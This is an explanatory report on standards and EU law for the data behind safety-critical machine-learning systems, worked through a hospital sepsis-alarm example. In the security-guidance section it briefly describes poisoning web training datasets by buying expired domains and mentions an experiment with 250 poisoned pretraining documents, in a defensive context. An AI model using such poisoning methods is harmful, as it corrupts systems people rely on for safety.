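The University of York distinguishes a dataset's balance, which concerns the number of samples in each class, from its completeness, which concerns how well it covers the operational domain. A dataset with equal numbers of sepsis and non-sepsis charts is balanced, but it is incomplete if it has no charts from transplant recipients and the system will be used on them.

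Balancing the data also changes what the scores mean. If one training chart in five shows sepsis but only one patient in 20 on the ward has it, the alarm will overestimate the risk. A score of 50 per cent then corresponds to an actual risk of about 17 per cent, so the table includes a correction.

The builders then test the alarm on 1,000 randomly chosen sepsis cases that they did not use in development. It catches 840 early enough, so the true rate is probably between 82 and 86 per cent. But only 40 of these patients had received a transplant, and the alarm catches 33 of them. With so few cases, the true rate for transplant recipients could be anywhere from about 71 to 94 per cent. The builders have to test the alarm on more transplant recipients or exclude them from the claim.

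Paterson and colleagues recommend filling the verification set with difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but the resulting score won't match the system's performance on an ordinary ward, so the builders also need a random sample.

Even if the data meet all four requirements, the alarm may have learned to rely on doctors' orders for lactate tests and blood cultures. It could then catch 84 per cent of cases "early" while mostly flagging patients whose condition doctors already suspected. It might miss the patients nobody suspects, who need the alarm most.

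The builders could answer this by repeating the test using only measurements taken before anyone ordered a culture or gave antibiotics. If the alarm still caught 80 per cent of cases, the argument would be much stronger. If it caught 45 per cent, they would have to withdraw the claim or limit it to patients doctors already suspect of having the condition.

### Aviation, cars and medical devices

Different industries have similar data requirements, but many of the documents that set them are still drafts or voluntary. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, expects builders to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show evidence that the data represent the system's declared operational domain (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications, which it describes as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace,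 a trade publication, reports that this proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. A separate EASA guidance paper, opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026).

Aerospace companies and regulators are also writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

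ISO/PAS 8800, published for car makers in December 2024, treats a dataset much like a safety-critical part. Developers write requirements for the dataset, analyse how faults in the data could cause a hazard, check the finished dataset and maintain it afterwards. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It supplements the industry's existing standards on electronic faults and on systems that work as designed but are not capable enough.

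FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, covers training and test data for medical devices. It recommends that makers explain where the data came from, how they kept the test data separate and how they set the reference standard, meaning the labels they treat as correct. If clinicians supplied the labels, the maker should describe the grading instructions, how much the clinicians' labels varied and how it settled disagreements. These recommendations are not binding, but the conditions FDA set when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore are binding on makers of similar products.

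A maker can also agree on future changes with FDA in advance, under the agency's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). For the alarm, such a plan might allow retraining on a fourth hospital's charts, provided the builders follow an agreed method for selecting the charts and testing the retrained alarm.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series applies to data for machine learning in any industry. Its parts cover terms, quality measures, management, processes and governance. A developer can use it to measure the share of missing values in a dataset, for example, but has to decide how many are acceptable for a use such as a sepsis alarm.

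| Document | What builders must show about data | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA specifications | Controlled collection and labelling, and a match with the operational domain | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | How they developed and assured an aircraft system that uses machine learning | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How they specified, checked and maintained the dataset | Published in 2024, voluntary |
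| FDA guidance on AI devices | Origin, separation of test data and basis of the labels | Draft issued in January 2025, non-binding |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Quality measures and a process for managing them | Parts 1 to 4 published in 2024 and part 5 in 2025, voluntary |

None of these documents requires experts to write the training data. Experts are involved mainly as labellers, reviewers and people who know what conditions the data should cover.

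### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data used to develop high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, so a developer who trained a medical alarm on data from American patients would have to justify using it in Stockholm. Developers need suitable procedures for recording where the data came from, labelling and cleaning the data, stating their assumptions, and checking for biases and gaps.

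These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval. A sepsis alarm would normally be in the second group because it is a medical device.

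A manufacturer that puts an alarm on the market before August 2028 can keep selling it without meeting Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design is unchanged. The European Commission can also limit particular requirements for products whose existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

For aircraft and cars, the Act leaves most requirements to industry-specific law, which must take the Act's rules for high-risk systems into account. EASA's proposal is an example.

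Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models, including the large language models that other companies build on, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary includes the large public datasets they used, the names of their web crawlers, the collection period and the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

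According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the disclosure requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and suppliers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Suppliers must also say whether they used text from other AI models and name those models, which could help a builder look for traits inherited from them.

The public summary of training data required by the EU AI Act has limited value for a safety argument. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act as saying that the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, and should help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. An inspector could learn that a medical website was in the corpus, but not which pages were included or whether they gave the right antibiotic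 dose. Microsoft's summary for MAI-Thinking-1 also lacks this detail.

A company that modifies someone else's model may also publish a summary that covers only its own additions. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin recommends that the form link to the original model's summary or explain why there isn't one.

### Guidance on keeping data secure

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. This voluntary guidance for government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure covers three risks.

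The guidance covers risks in the data supply chain. A web dataset is often a list of addresses from which each user downloads the files separately, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents. The guidance recommends publishing fingerprints of the original files so that users can detect the change. It also covers other ways of deliberately poisoning data, and data drift, where the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. In a hospital, a new blood analyser that gives slightly higher lactate readings could cause drift.

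The agencies recommend tracking provenance, signing approved versions, limiting access, encrypting stored data and repeating the risk assessment regularly. They also say that the supplier of a finished model should be able to describe its data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, and that buyers should be cautious without that assurance. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier could still certify data containing the 250 poisoned documents from the pretraining experiment if nobody had found them.

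In December 2025, many of the same agencies published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They did not replace the data guidance, but they took a firmer position on language models, advising that these should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems.

### When nobody can inspect the pretraining data

Suppose the builders want a general language model in the alarm. They can document every chart they add, but not the trillions of tokens the supplier used for pretraining. The amended Article 10 sets criteria for training, validation and testing data "whenever such data sets are used", which doesn't settle whether a supplier's web text counts as the alarm's own training data. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, argues that builders in this position can't meet the article for the pretraining data. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the article,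 and they could resolve this.

Builders have four main ways to deal with the problem.

| Option | In the sepsis alarm | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the model | Use only a small model trained on documented charts | The security agencies, for safety decisions in industrial control |
| Confine it | The language model explains a score that it cannot change | EASA's approach to tools points this way |
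| Test and monitor | The language model helps set the score, and the builders watch for failures | Companies that already deploy general models |
| Demand supplier evidence | The contract requires data records, known failures and access for testing | The EU and the May 2025 guidance |

Excluding the language model gives the clearest assurance case, but loses whatever the model could learn from nurses' notes, which may contain early signs that don't appear in any measurement. Aviation has a temporary form of exclusion, since EASA's proposed specifications don't yet cover generative AI. The omission reflects the order in which the agency is writing its rules, not a permanent decision against language models.

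Confining the model keeps some of the benefit. EASA says a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it when people rely on the output without such a check. A program could compare every number in the alarm's explanation with the chart and hide the explanation if any number is wrong. Checking whether the explanation left out something important would be much harder.

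The boundary also has to keep the language model's unchecked output out of the score. If the model reads the notes each hour and passes "mottled skin" to the small model, it affects the score, and nobody will check every reading. The builders could instead use it during development to suggest signs worth recording, and have intensivists review each suggestion. Letting a nurse overrule the alarm isn't a sufficient boundary either. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and a nurse may well believe a fluent but wrong explanation.

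Companies that rely on testing can cite AI Consult, which reduced errors in Nairobi clinics although it ran on a general model. Thomson Reuters also built its legal model on Qwen without any control over the original training data. Testing works well for common failures, but under the 3/*n* rule, ruling out rare ones takes an impractical number of tests. Monitoring can also miss rare failures. If a hidden fault affects one patient in 10,000, a hospital group that treats 20,000 patients a year will have about two failures a year, and each will look like an ordinary missed case of sepsis.

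The EU's July amendments strengthen the case for asking suppliers for evidence. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the builder on what information, technical access and help it will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. National authorities will be able to fine companies that don't comply. These duties start on the same delayed dates as Article 10.

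Under the amended law, when a builder turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share documentation and known failures. The provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Builders should therefore check the provider's terms before they design anything around its product.

The most defensible choice for the sepsis alarm is to calculate the score with a small model trained on charts that can be inspected, and to use the language model only for explanations. The builders should still ask for the supplier's evidence and test the explanations, because a misleading one could delay treatment. If a trial showed that the language model caught many more cases when it also set the score, that choice might change, because rejecting a better alarm over its unclear origins would also lead to deaths.

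### Do the requirements prevent failures?

No published comparison establishes that systems meeting these data requirements fail less often than similar systems that don't. Such evidence could hardly exist yet for the EU's duties for high-risk AI, which haven't started, or for the joint aviation standard, which is still a draft. ISO/PAS 8800 is also too new to have a clear effect on crashes, because cars take years to develop. Worked examples such as the SMIRK case show that engineers can complete the AMLAS process, but there is no version of SMIRK built without AMLAS to compare it with.

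The closest evidence concerns testing. In 2025, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 FDA-authorised AI medical devices and found that 60 had been recalled. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. This may be because better evidence before approval prevents problems, or because careful companies both test more and build better products. The study also provides little evidence about training data.

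Under the EU's delayed dates, sepsis alarms already on sale in August 2028 can continue unchanged, while new designs must meet Article 10. This will let researchers compare how often each group misses sepsis in the same hospitals. Newer alarms may be better for other reasons, so the strongest comparison would be between designs released shortly before and shortly after the deadline.
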